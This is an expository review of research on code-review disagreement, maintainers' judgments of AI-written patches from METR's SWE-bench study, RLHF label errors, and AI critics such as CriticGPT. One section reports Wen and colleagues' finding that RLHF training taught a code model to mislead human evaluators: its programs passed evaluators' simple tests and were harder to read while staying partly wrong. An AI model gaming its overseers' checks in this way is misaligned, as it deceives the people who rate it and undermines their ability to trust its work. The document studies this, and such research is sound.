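Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, in *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (2020), studied 49,694 patches with more than one reviewer. The patches came from Nova and Neutron, which are parts of the cloud platform OpenStack, and from QtBase and Qt Creator, which are parts of the application toolkit Qt. The same revision received both a positive and a negative score in 32 percent of the patches in Nova, 37 percent in Neutron, 19 percent in QtBase and 15 percent in Qt Creator.

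OpenStack's higher rates don't necessarily mean that its reviewers disagree more, because the number of reviewers could explain the whole difference. Patches without opposing scores had a little over two reviewers on average in the Qt projects and about four in the OpenStack ones. If reviewers scored independently and each gave a positive score 90 percent of the time whatever the patch, two reviewers would give opposing scores to 18 percent of patches, and four would do so for 34 percent.

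In practice, reviewers don't score independently. In both communities, they often hold back once a colleague has objected, and wait for the next revision. This may be why the positive score came first in about 80 percent of the cases in the published counts (the paper's summary gives 70 percent). Because reviewers hold back, some disagreements never appear in the scores.

However, many opposing scores aren't disagreements. Hirao and colleagues read 630 patches whose only opposing scores were +1 and −1, and judged that 407 (65 percent) involved no real divergence. In most cases where the +1 came first, the second reviewer had raised a problem that the first hadn't found, as reviewer B did. Such +1/−1 patches made up just over half of all those with opposing scores, so removing 65 percent of them would reduce the overall rate from 27 to about 18 percent of patches with several reviewers. The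 true rate could be lower, because the researchers didn't check patches with a +2 and a −1, which are also common, or higher, because they didn't count reviewers who disagreed only in comments or across revisions.

When core reviewers gave both a +2 and a −2, the disagreement was nearly always real. In one QtBase review, one reviewer approved the patch and another blocked it because it didn't cover enough. The two argued for five days without agreeing. A month later the patch's author, who had taken no part in the argument, abandoned it and never submitted another patch to QtBase.

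### What happened to the disputed patches

Projects merged most patches with opposing scores. When the opposing scores were equally strong, they merged 71 percent on average. The merge rate also varied greatly with the order of the scores.

| Scores, in the order given | Nova | Neutron | QtBase | Qt Creator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +2, then −2 | 46% | 58% | 56% | 43% |
| −2, then +2 | 94% | 92% | 82% | 75% |
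| +2, then −1 | 83% | 88% | 81% | 81% |
| −1, then +2 | 93% | 96% | 90% | 96% |
| +1, then −2 | 34% | 19% | 28% | 59% |
| −2, then +1 | 50% | 33% | 50% | 56% |
| +1, then −1 | 69% | 71% | 73% | 81% |
| −1, then +1 | 66% | 65% | 70% | 90% |

A core reviewer who gives +2 after a colleague's −2 has usually been able to read the objection, while one who gives +2 first has not. Hirao and colleagues suggest that a late supporter may encourage the author to revise the patch and get it accepted. But core reviewers may give a late +2 only when they can already see that the objection will be resolved, in which case the score predicts the merge without causing it. The figures for −2 followed by +2 are also imprecise outside Nova, as they rest on 24 patches in Neutron, 11 in QtBase and four in Qt Creator.

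To find out what the core reviewers disagreed about, the researchers read every Nova and QtBase patch that had both a +2 and a −2. The table gives the combined counts for the two projects. Some patches had more than one concern.

| Concern behind the −2, or how it was resolved | Abandoned patches (127) | Merged patches (181) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Release timing or dependence on another patch | 31 | 78 |
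| Design | 51 | 30 |
| Unnecessary or already fixed elsewhere | 39 | 11 |
| Implementation (bugs, readability, compatibility) | 4 | 23 |
| Tests | 3 | 16 |
| Project policy | 3 | 8 |
| Objector persuaded to withdraw the −2 | – | 26 |

The most common concern was release timing, which had little to do with the quality of the code. Before a release, a senior Nova reviewer would give a "procedural −2" to keep new patches out, and withdraw it once the release was finished. The reviewer who had given the +2 might have agreed entirely with the delay. All but two of the 109 timing cases came from Nova, so they reflect how one project manages releases. These cases don't explain the effect of score order, though. Without them, Nova merged roughly 35 percent of the patches that received a +2 and then a −2, and nearly all of those that received the −2 first.

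These disputes were rarely about bugs. The implementation row covers only 27 of the 308 patches, and it also includes readability and compatibility. This fits the common claim that reviewers agree about functional defects, at least once someone has pointed them out. An approver has little reason to defend a bug, so the author fixes it without further dispute.

The evidence on design supports the claim less strongly. Design was the main reason for abandoning disputed patches, but in Nova reviewers raised it about as often for abandoned patches without opposing scores (45 of 109) as for those with both a +2 and a −2 (45 of 104). Reviewers of the undisputed patches may have agreed about the design, or those who disagreed may have chosen not to argue.

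A reviewer's role also affects how they vote. Hirao and colleagues found that, among the five most active reviewers in each project, 16 of the 20 were more likely to give a −2 after positive scores than a +2 after negative ones. The other four, senior members with managerial duties, never blocked a patch that colleagues had scored positively. They seemed to join late to approve high-priority work. In terms of the model, their job gave them a high threshold regardless of their opinion of the code.

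### Reviewers who often disagree with the outcome

If some reviewers have unusual thresholds, their votes should often differ from the final decision. An earlier study of about 111,000 reviews from Qt and OpenStack, *The Impact of a Low Level of Agreement among Reviewers* (Hirao, Ihara and colleagues, 2016), calculated how often each reviewer's past votes had matched the outcome. A positive vote matched if the project merged the patch, and a negative vote, which included a 0, matched if the author revised or abandoned it. For example, a reviewer who gave +1 to a first version that the author then had to revise, and +1 to a second version that the project merged, had a 50 percent level of agreement.

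Experienced reviewers tended to have higher levels of agreement. In both communities, reviews that included someone with a low level of agreement took longer and received more comments.

Hirao and colleagues recommend that patch authors who want a quick decision invite reviewers with a high level of agreement. That advice may be risky, because low agreement can come from either an unusual threshold for accepting patches or missed problems, and the measure doesn't separate the two. In their example, a low-agreement reviewer approved a patch after overlooking a problem with its test cases. Another reviewer might disagree with the outcome because they notice problems that everyone else misses. Inviting only reviewers who match the majority would exclude both. The researchers acknowledge that both sides of a disagreement can be right, and that ordinary reviewers may go along with committers,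 who make the final decision. Experienced reviewers may also match the outcome more often because they have more influence over it.

They also report that 15 percent of Qt decisions and 31 percent of OpenStack decisions didn't follow the majority of votes. These figures appear to include ties, and without them the published counts give about 2 percent for Qt and 21 percent for OpenStack. In three quarters of the OpenStack cases, the project merged a patch with more negative than positive votes. The negative votes may have concerned an early version that the author later fixed, so these merges don't necessarily mean that anyone overruled the reviewers.

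### Maintainers judging AI-written patches

In OpenStack and Qt, reviewers could see one another's scores and the author could respond. Neither was possible when METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked maintainers to judge finished patches. Its study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI system receives an issue's description and the code from before the fix, and writes a patch. An automated grader then runs one set of tests to check that the patch fixes the issue and another to check that existing features still work.

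METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn and one each from the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. Their projects accounted for 95 of the 500 issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The automated grader had passed 265 of these patches. It had failed the other 31, which METR used only to check the grader.

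The maintainers also reviewed 47 golden patches, the human-written fixes that the projects had originally merged. They knew that people had written some of the patches but were not told which ones. METR put each patch in a private copy of the project on GitHub and asked the maintainers to review it as they normally would, with two exceptions. They had to ignore missing tests, because the models had not been asked to write any, and they had no continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that projects usually run on each change. METR told them that the patches had passed a test-based grader.

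For each patch, the maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, and estimated how far it had got towards being ready to merge, from 0 to 100 percent. A maintainer who requested changes also chose a main reason:

- **Core functionality:** the patch doesn't fix the issue properly or has bugs.
- **Breaks other code:** the patch damages something else in the project.
- **Code quality:** the patch is verbose, ignores the project's standards or has similar faults.

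### The golden patches as a baseline

The maintainers accepted 68 percent of the golden patches, although their own projects had merged every one. The golden patches in the sample changed only about 17 lines on average, so size doesn't explain the rejections. The maintainers rated about 85 percent of the patches at least 80 percent of the way to a mergeable change, and the average rating was about 90 percent. If every accepted patch was in that 85 percent, then about half of the rejected ones were too. METR concludes that subjective judgment plays some part in the last step before acceptance.

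This is the most direct evidence here on whether two people reach the same verdict on the same code, but all 47 original verdicts were "accept". The chance-corrected agreement between the old and new verdicts is therefore zero, however many patches the maintainers accept. To measure agreement, METR would also have needed human patches that the projects had rejected. Some of the 32 percent may reflect changes in a project's standards over the years rather than differences between people. The original reviewers also had information that the new ones lacked, such as test results and perhaps a conversation with the author.

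METR used the golden patches to adjust the AI scores. Maintainers accepted 68 percent of these human-written patches, though all had been good enough to merge, so a model whose patches were as good would also score only 68 percent. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34 percent of its patches accepted scores 50 percent. The automated grader's scores didn't change, because all golden patches pass its tests.

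METR's published figures imply that, on average, about 57 percent of the AI patches passed the grader and maintainers accepted about 22 percent. METR counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected. Dividing by 0.68 adjusts the acceptance rate to about 32 percent. After this adjustment, METR reports an average gap of 24.2 percentage points between the grader and the maintainers. METR summarises this by saying that roughly half of the test-passing patches were not good enough to merge, though the averages suggest slightly over 40 percent.

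The adjustment is based on only 47 patches, so the true acceptance rate for golden patches could plausibly be anywhere from 55 to 81 percent. METR didn't include this uncertainty in its error margins. A baseline of 55 percent would reduce the gap to about 17 points, and one of 81 percent would increase it to about 30. In either case, the maintainers accepted AI patches much less often than the test results alone would suggest.

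To test whether strict maintainers explained part of the gap, METR also counted a patch as a success if the maintainer rated it at least 80 percent of the way to being mergeable. This reduced the gap from 35 to 24 points, before any adjustment for the golden patches. About a third of the unadjusted gap came from patches that were close to acceptable, and the rest from patches that the maintainers thought needed more substantial work.

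### Why maintainers rejected patches that passed the tests

Code quality was one frequent reason for rejecting patches. METR found that GPT-5 was substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the share of accepted patches hardly changed, but many more patches passed the tests and were rejected only for their quality.

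Maintainers also rejected some test-passing patches because the patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had more patches accepted than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also reported more failures of core functionality in its patches that had passed the grader. Tests check only the cases someone thought to include, so a person reading the code can find functional defects that the tests miss. The maintainers couldn't run the project's tests, though, and METR didn't have anyone verify the defects they reported, so some may have been mistakes.

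The categories are uncertain. One maintainer gave one main reason for each rejection, so a patch with both a bug and poor names appears in only one category. Since Beller and colleagues' raters often disagreed about whether a change was functional, a second maintainer might have agreed with these rejections but put some of them in a different category.

### One maintainer per patch

METR had one maintainer review each patch, so its data can't separate a project's standards from a person's. It found an average gap between grader and maintainer of 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. The difference between scikit-learn and pytest is too large to be chance, but only one pytest maintainer took part. That maintainer may be stricter than their colleagues, or pytest may be a more demanding project. METR split the scikit-learn patches at random between two maintainers, so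 their verdicts on the same patch can't be compared either.

METR checked whether maintainers became stricter or more lenient as they saw more solutions to the same issue. The maintainers reviewed patches in rounds, with at most one patch per issue in each round, and the round had no detectable effect on acceptance.

The comparison between AI and human patches has other limits. The maintainers may have recognised some golden patches from the projects' history and accepted them more readily, which would raise the baseline and make the AI patches look worse. People had also usually revised the golden patches in response to reviewers, while each model had one attempt and no feedback. A request for changes to an AI patch is therefore closer to the first round of an ordinary review than to a final rejection. METR doesn't claim that the models can't write acceptable patches, and expects that better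 prompting could fix many of the problems.

### Faulty tests and newer models

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the automated grader. To test this, it had them review the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues, and found one issue where the grader had rejected valid work. The sample was small and not randomly chosen.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives more reason for doubt. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each task. It found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4 percent of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct patch that uses a different name fails. Other tests check features missing from the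 description.

The 82 flawed tasks make up 16 percent of the benchmark. Suppose the same share of METR's tasks was flawed, every model wrote a correct patch for each of them, and the grader rejected all of these patches. If maintainers accepted them at the same rate as the test-passing patches (39 percent), the overall acceptance rate would rise from 22 to about 28 percent, and the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 to about 15 points. A gap would therefore remain even in this case, which is close to the worst for METR's assumption.

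The audit also shows how much independent reviewers can miss. OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 candidate tasks for SWE-bench Verified to remove these same kinds of flaw. The audit's reviewers had an advantage because they examined only tasks that a strong model often failed.

OpenAI also found that newer models could reproduce some of the golden patches or task descriptions, which means they had seen them in training. Scores on the benchmark can therefore rise without any improvement in ability. OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after finding that roughly 30 percent of its tasks were also flawed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

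No one appears to have repeated METR's study with models released in 2026. The blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* uses METR's data to argue that models had not improved at programming for more than a year, but notes that nobody had measured merge rates as carefully for models after Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR is more cautious about trends. It estimated that maintainers' acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's scores, but the difference wasn't significant at the 5 percent level. When METR included only models that led the field at release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

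The closest thing to a successor is FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and defined what "mergeable" means for those projects. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the grading, which uses hidden tests and a list of criteria written by the maintainers. FrontierCode measures whether a new model meets those criteria, but not how often a second maintainer of the same project would have set different ones.

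## Human ratings of AI-written code as training data

METR's maintainers judged patches from finished models, but AI developers also collect people's judgments of code to train models. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), turns raters' preferences into a score and trains the model to produce output that scores higher. A mistake many raters make can therefore affect all the code the model writes afterwards.

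### From comparisons to a score

For code, the method works like this:

1. A model writes two or more programs for the same request, and a rater picks the better one.
2. Developers use many such picks to train a reward model, a second model that scores any program so that the scores predict which one raters will pick.
3. Developers train the code-writing model to produce programs with high scores. No person looks at most of these programs.

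The Bradley–Terry formula, a common choice for step 2, links the scores *r* of programs A and B to the probability that a rater prefers A:

$$P(A \text{ preferred})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

If raters split evenly between programs A and B, the reward model's scores for them are equal. If raters pick A 73 percent of the time, A's score is higher by 1. The model is trained on the picks without the reasons, so a pick made for correctness counts the same as one made for tidy comments.

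### When raters miss the bug

Suppose raters compare the faulty `average` function from earlier with `f`, the correct but badly named version. Those who notice that `average` stops one element early will pick `f`, but the rest will probably pick `average` for its clear names.

Let *p* be the probability that a rater notices the bug, as in the detection model. If the rater doesn't notice it, appearance decides, and *q* is the probability that appearance favours the correct program. The label, meaning the recorded pick, is then right with probability

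$$p+(1-p)q$$

Suppose a rater notices a bug with probability p and, after missing it, still prefers the correct program with probability q. The label is then right with probability p + (1 − p)q. If q = 0.3, this is 0.58 when p = 0.4 but only 0.37 when p = 0.1, so in the second case raters usually prefer the buggy program. The break-even point is p = 0.29. At the detection rates in Braz and colleagues' experiment, labels would be right about 45 percent of the time for the unchecked amount and three quarters of the time for the SQL injection.

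The buggy program can win most comparisons only if q, the chance that a rater who misses the bug still picks the correct program, is below 0.5. That is plausible for some bugs, because correct code often needs extra lines for special cases and a version without them looks cleaner. If appearance were unrelated to correctness, q would be 0.5, and labels would be right more often than wrong at any detection rate above zero.

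Hiring more raters helps only if they combine their opinions in the right way. The table compares one rater, three raters who vote, and three raters who tell each other about any bug they notice. In the last case, everyone accepts a bug once someone points it out, and if nobody notices it, one of them chooses based on how the code looks.

| Chance that a rater notices the bug | One rater | Three raters, majority vote | Three raters who share bug reports |
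| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 58% | 62% | 85% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 31% | 49% |

When a bug is hard to see, majority voting makes the label worse, because two raters who missed the bug outvote the one who found it. Collecting more labels doesn't help either, because it averages out random errors, but here raters tend to prefer the wrong program. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if raters prefer the correct program 58% of the time, it scores 0.32 higher than the incorrect one. If they prefer it 37% of the time, it scores 0.53 lower.

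The arithmetic assumes that no rater sees a nonexistent bug in the correct program. It also treats p and q as fixed, although training changes the programs that raters see.

### Training on checks that people make

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how training a model affects people's ability to judge its programs. They had too few human ratings of code to train a reward model, so they designed a reward that imitated the raters. In a pilot study, evaluators typically checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem. Each problem had 34 tests on average. They used this reward to train a seven-billion-parameter code model.

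Ten students with Python experience then judged programs written before and after training. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Their approval rate was 14.3 percentage points higher for the programs written after training, although the share of correct programs had barely risen. Their error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 percent. The trained model made fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, and its code was harder to read. Some of its programs were partly wrong but still passed every test the students wrote. In terms of the arithmetic above, training had removed the bugs with a high p and left those with a low p.

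The students' judgments correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the truth. If their mistakes had been independent, the correlation between two students would have been about 0.49 squared, or 0.24, so they must have made many of the same mistakes, perhaps because they wrote similar tests. A developer who measured only agreement would have overestimated the labels' accuracy.

The reward was simulated, which might explain part of the effect. But Wen and colleagues also ran an experiment on questions about long texts, using a reward model trained on real preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two AI models. Approval again rose without a matching gain in correctness. Both experiments used small models, so the effect may be a different size in current ones.

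### When both programs work

When programs A and B are both correct, raters choose between them by taste. If each rater prefers A with probability 0.6, two raters agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time, barely more than the 50 percent expected by chance. The reward model still scores A higher by 0.41, which is more than the 0.32 lead a correct program gets over a buggy one when 40 percent of raters notice the bug. A mild shared preference can therefore count for more in training than a functional defect.

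Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, measured such tastes directly. They assembled 2,944 pairs of Python solutions. The two solutions in a pair solve the same problem but differ in one respect, such as the amount of commenting. Three experts, from a pool of 73 with computer science degrees, rated each pair from 0 (strongly prefer the first) to 5 (strongly prefer the second). The table shows how far apart two experts' ratings of the same pair were on average.

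| How the two versions differ | Average gap between two experts |
| --- | --- |
| Amount of commenting | 1.93 |
| Division into functions | 1.81 |
| Growth of running time or memory with input size | 1.67 |
| Readability | 1.49 |
| All pairs | 1.74 |
| Ratings chosen at random | 1.94 |

The last row assumes that people use all six points equally often. If the experts favoured some points, the right baseline would be different, so the comparison is rough. Even so, one expert's view on commenting seems almost useless for predicting another's. The gap for readability may be smaller because Mokhova and colleagues paired versions that scored very differently on a readability formula.

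Their published example is a function that generates Fibonacci numbers, written once with few comments and once with many. One expert strongly preferred the heavily commented version (5), and the other two preferred the sparse one (1 each). A reward model trained on these ratings would favour sparse comments, even for the first expert. The function also has a boundary bug that nobody asked the experts about. It rejects negative numbers but crashes when the input is 0.

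The experts also disagreed about running time, though it seems a more factual question than commenting. One program can be faster on typical inputs and slower on the worst ones, and some experts and the AI model GPT-5 made assumptions that the problem description didn't settle. Differing forecasts like these also divide reviewers of design.

A rater who only reads two programs may not know whether both work. In *BigCodeArena*, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe a public site where people run two AI-written programs before they vote. They argue that people need to see code run to judge its quality reliably, and cite earlier studies in which people often misjudged correctness from only reading the code.

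Zhuo and colleagues give the example of two programs for a photo-gallery website. The source code of both looks reasonable, but only one produces a working grid of pictures. A rater who runs them can see which one works, while a rater who only reads them may have to judge by how the code looks. They also found that most of the AI models they tested as judges predicted people's votes better when given the results of running the programs, though this is only indirect evidence about human raters. Running the programs doesn't remove the influence of taste, because a rater who opens a web page also sees how attractive it is.

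### CriticGPT

Another way to improve labels is to help raters notice more bugs. At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques of ChatGPT's code (*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024). In one example, a user asked for a function that opens files only inside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's function checked whether the path began with `/safedir`, and CriticGPT pointed out that directories with similar names would pass. For example, the function would accept a file in `/safedir2`. A rater who tested one file inside the directory and another in an unrelated place would miss the bug.

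McAleese and colleagues also trained CriticGPT with human feedback, which required people to rank critiques. They expected contractors to struggle with this on ordinary code, because a critique can make obscure claims and a contractor may not know what the critique missed. So they had contractors insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and describe each bug as if they had caught it in code review. To keep the bugs difficult, contractors were supposed to check that an existing AI critic overlooked each one in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then ranked three AI critiques and their own description, without knowing which was which. Contractors typically rated their own work more highly than independent raters did.

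The researchers tested the result on two sets of bugs. The inserted bugs were more severe and harder for people to find, but they weren't typical of ChatGPT's mistakes. The naturally occurring bugs came from answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear problem. Because a person had already caught each of these bugs, they are easier to find, and the set leaves out the natural bugs that raters overlook, which are the ones that produce wrong labels.

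For comparison, contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT reviewed the same code. Their median self-reported experience with Python was five years, and they took about 50 minutes per task. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues thought the main reason was that the contractors made fewer comments. They also mentioned gaps in the contractors' knowledge, such as of particular Python libraries, and the difficulty of some bugs. They accepted that some people could outperform the models.

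Raters who didn't know the source of a critique preferred CriticGPT's to the contractors' more than 80 percent of the time on inserted bugs and 63 percent of the time on natural ones. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) points out that these results compare critiques with one another and don't measure the share of all natural bugs that the critic would find.

### Invented bugs and human–model teams

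CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and raised trivial points much more often than people did, though less often than ChatGPT. One cause is length, since a critique that makes more claims is more likely to include both the real bug and a false one. To adjust the balance between finding real bugs and reporting false ones, the researchers generated 28 critiques of each program and chose the one with the highest total of its reward-model score and a bonus for each comment. A larger bonus gave longer critiques. They didn't know which balance would produce the best training data.

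In another arrangement, contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, mostly by keeping or deleting comments and less often by rewording them or adding their own. These critiques were more complete than those contractors wrote alone, and raters preferred them in 60 percent of comparisons. The edited critiques were no more complete than CriticGPT's own, but they included fewer invented bugs and trivial points.

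Bugs that a critic invents can also produce wrong labels. Suppose a critic raises the chance that a rater notices the real bug from 0.4 to 0.6, but a fifth of the raters who still miss it believe a false report about the correct program. With q = 0.3, the label is right with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 0.70, compared with 0.58 without the critic. The critic therefore helps with this pair, but when both programs are correct, the same false report would only add errors.

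### Agreement with and without a known bug

McAleese and colleagues also compared how contractors rated the same critiques. Agreement was significantly higher on whether a critique mentioned a known bug than on whether it was complete or contained trivial points. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better overall, especially for code that earlier raters had simply marked down. They agreed significantly more often when the code had an inserted bug and a written description of it.

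The question about the known bug is easier than confirming a defect, because the contractor already has a description of the bug and only has to check whether the critique mentions it. The improvement in overall preference comes only partly from the description, because the inserted bugs were also more severe, and a critique that misses a severe bug is plainly worse. The results still match those for *CR-Bench-v2* and CardDemo, where people or AI judges agreed more when they had something definite to check against.

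This agreement seems to have mattered for training. Critics trained without inserted bugs performed far worse, and the researchers suspect that inconsistent rankings produced a worse reward model. Their evidence is indirect because the two sets of training data also differed in other ways and GPT-4 did the scoring in this test.

### "Flawless" answers and pairs with a known winner

The researchers next ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless." When it reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer with the critique. In 24 percent of these cases, the reviewers said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who judged "flawless" answers without a critique marked down only 6 percent.

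The two percentages have different bases, since the 24 percent covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. If it had reported problems in a quarter of the answers, 24 percent of those would be 6 percent of the total. Some reviewers may also have accepted a mistaken critique. Most of the tasks weren't about code, so the result is better evidence about ratings of AI answers in general than about ratings of code.

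Second raters marked down 6 percent of the "flawless" answers, but some of the other 94 percent may also have had flaws. If a second rater notices 30 percent of the flaws that a first rater missed, then about 20 percent of the "flawless" answers had a flaw.

A further experiment measured label accuracy more directly. The researchers gave contractors pairs of solutions to hard competition problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Accuracy fell as the problems got harder, and critiques did not significantly improve it. The critic was an early version that wrote one critique per solution. The researchers suspected that it had too little computing power for the task, since they had generated many solutions to each problem to find one that passed.

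They never trained a code-writing model on the improved labels, which would have been expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better models and warned that critics might introduce consistent biases of their own.

### After CriticGPT

OpenAI's next published step moved away from rating data. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe an AI reviewer for real pull requests. CriticGPT saw only short pieces of code, whereas this reviewer can search the whole project and run programs. The researchers deliberately let it miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. They want each comment to be worth the attention it takes:

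$$P(\text{correct})\times C_{\text{saved}}-C_{\text{checking}}-P(\text{incorrect})\times C_{\text{false alarm}}>0$$

Suppose a real bug would take 60 minutes to deal with later, checking the comment takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The comment is then worth making if it has more than a 21 percent chance of being correct. A comment that saves only two minutes isn't worth making even if it is certain to be correct.

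Trębacz and colleagues use different settings for training, where they say false alarms matter less than missed mistakes. They also say that OpenAI relies on automated checks when it trains models to write code. The label arithmetic therefore applies only to the part of training that depends on people's preferences. Human judgment is still necessary, since METR's maintainers rejected many patches that had passed the tests.

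*Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trains small critics to guide a larger coding model while it works, using data from Claude Opus 4.6 and an AI judge instead of human raters. The critics raised the results of six coding agents on SWE-bench Verified by 5.6 to 16.0 percent. Neither project repeated McAleese and colleagues' comparison of how closely raters agree, so that comparison remains evidence from 2024 about contractors rating GPT-4-era output.

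### More code for each reviewer

Critics can raise p, but heavier workloads may lower it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests. The data cover 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, about 90 percent of new pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code, and output per developer had roughly doubled.

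The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. Review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | By the end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

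The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, so most of the extra work was approving pull requests without comment. For every 100 pull requests before the target, 61 had no written human comment. A later period of the same length produced 310, of which about 245 had none, four times as many.

Review records from this company would be poor training data. About half of all pull requests received a silent approval. A developer that used approvals as labels would get more labels as output grew, but reviewers would have given each one less attention.

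He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes didn't rise, and authors were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. But these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed, and they don't assess maintainability. The company may also have had AI write its safer changes. Its generous budget for AI tools and many new code repositories made it a favourable case, so the results may not be typical.

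Changes labeled as AI-written also took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month. They drew about 9 percent more human comments but didn't go through more rounds of review. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds on AI-generated code.

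Their own survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries suggests another reason for caution about using review outcomes as labels. Respondents said they didn't reject pull requests simply because AI had written them. Their willingness to review depended on whether the change was limited in scope, fitted the project and had been tested beyond the automatic checks. They also wanted the contributor to answer questions and someone to maintain the code after it was merged. These are stated preferences, and reviewers may behave differently in practice. If the answers are accurate, though, a rejection can mean that nobody replied to the reviewer's questions, and a reward model trained on it would give a lower score to code that may have had nothing wrong with it.

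## AI reviewers, executable checks and later maintenance cost as evidence

A team that can't rely on its approvals or ratings can look for evidence that depends less on one person's opinion. An AI reviewer can read every change and point out bugs that people would miss. Tests can show whether code meets a reviewer's requirement if the requirement can be stated precisely. Neither shows whether a design was a good choice. To judge that, a team has to see how hard the code is to change later.

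### How many known bugs AI reviewers find

Most benchmarks for AI reviewers compare a tool's comments with those that human reviewers left on the same change, so a tool can lose points for reporting a real problem that people missed. Some recent benchmarks instead use old pull requests that introduced a known bug, and count how often the tool's comments identify it. *CR-Bench-v2*, whose three experts often disagreed about the value of a comment, used 174 such pull requests to test GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and the open-weight models GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 4 31B. Each model reviewed the changes in one pass and, in a second set-up, criticised and revised its own review. With revision, GPT-5-mini found 33.7 percent of the bugs and GPT-5.2 found 33.0 percent, the two best results. Google's commercial tool Gemini Code Assist found 8.1 percent, although AI judges rated 78 percent of its comments useful.

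Both Gemini figures can be right, because one is a share of bugs and the other a share of comments. A tool that left a sensible remark about error messages on every pull request but never found the bug would score 0 percent on the first measure and 100 percent on the second.

The four models saw only the description and the changed lines, and could not open other files or run the program. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, let AI agents search the whole repository and found much higher detection rates. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from one large company's private code. Human reviewers had caught half of the open-source bugs before the merge, and the other half had surfaced later. Claude Opus 5, the best model, identified 71.9 percent of the bugs in its five most severe comments.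 Claude Opus 4.6, from five months earlier, identified 47.7 percent.

There was little disagreement about whether a comment matched the known bug. Fleiss' kappa among the three AI judges was 0.95, and the panel's agreement with human labels on 40 reviews was 0.89. Like CriticGPT's raters, the judges and human labelers all had a description of one specific bug to look for.

The 71.9 percent is the average of 79.6 percent for the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2 percent for those they had missed. Neither figure can be compared with a human detection rate, since people had by definition caught all of the first group and none of the second. But together they suggest how many bugs human reviewers and an agent would each add to what the other finds. Suppose a set of changes contains 100 bugs and human reviewers catch 30, roughly the rate in the test-first experiment. At the benchmark's rates,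 the agent would find 24 of those 30 and 45 of the other 70, or 69 in all. The human reviewers would add the six that the agent missed among their 30, for a total of 75.

This estimate probably overstates the agent's performance. The researchers had used a language model to discard vague bug reports, and they didn't measure how many of the agent's other comments were wrong. On the company's private code, which can't have been in the models' training data, performance dropped by up to 25.5 percent. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the drop to bugs that a reader can't infer from the changed lines alone. Agents also did worse on large, mixed changes and on bugs that require connecting distant pieces of code, which are hard for people too. They rarely ran the code and sometimes trusted a misleading description or comment.

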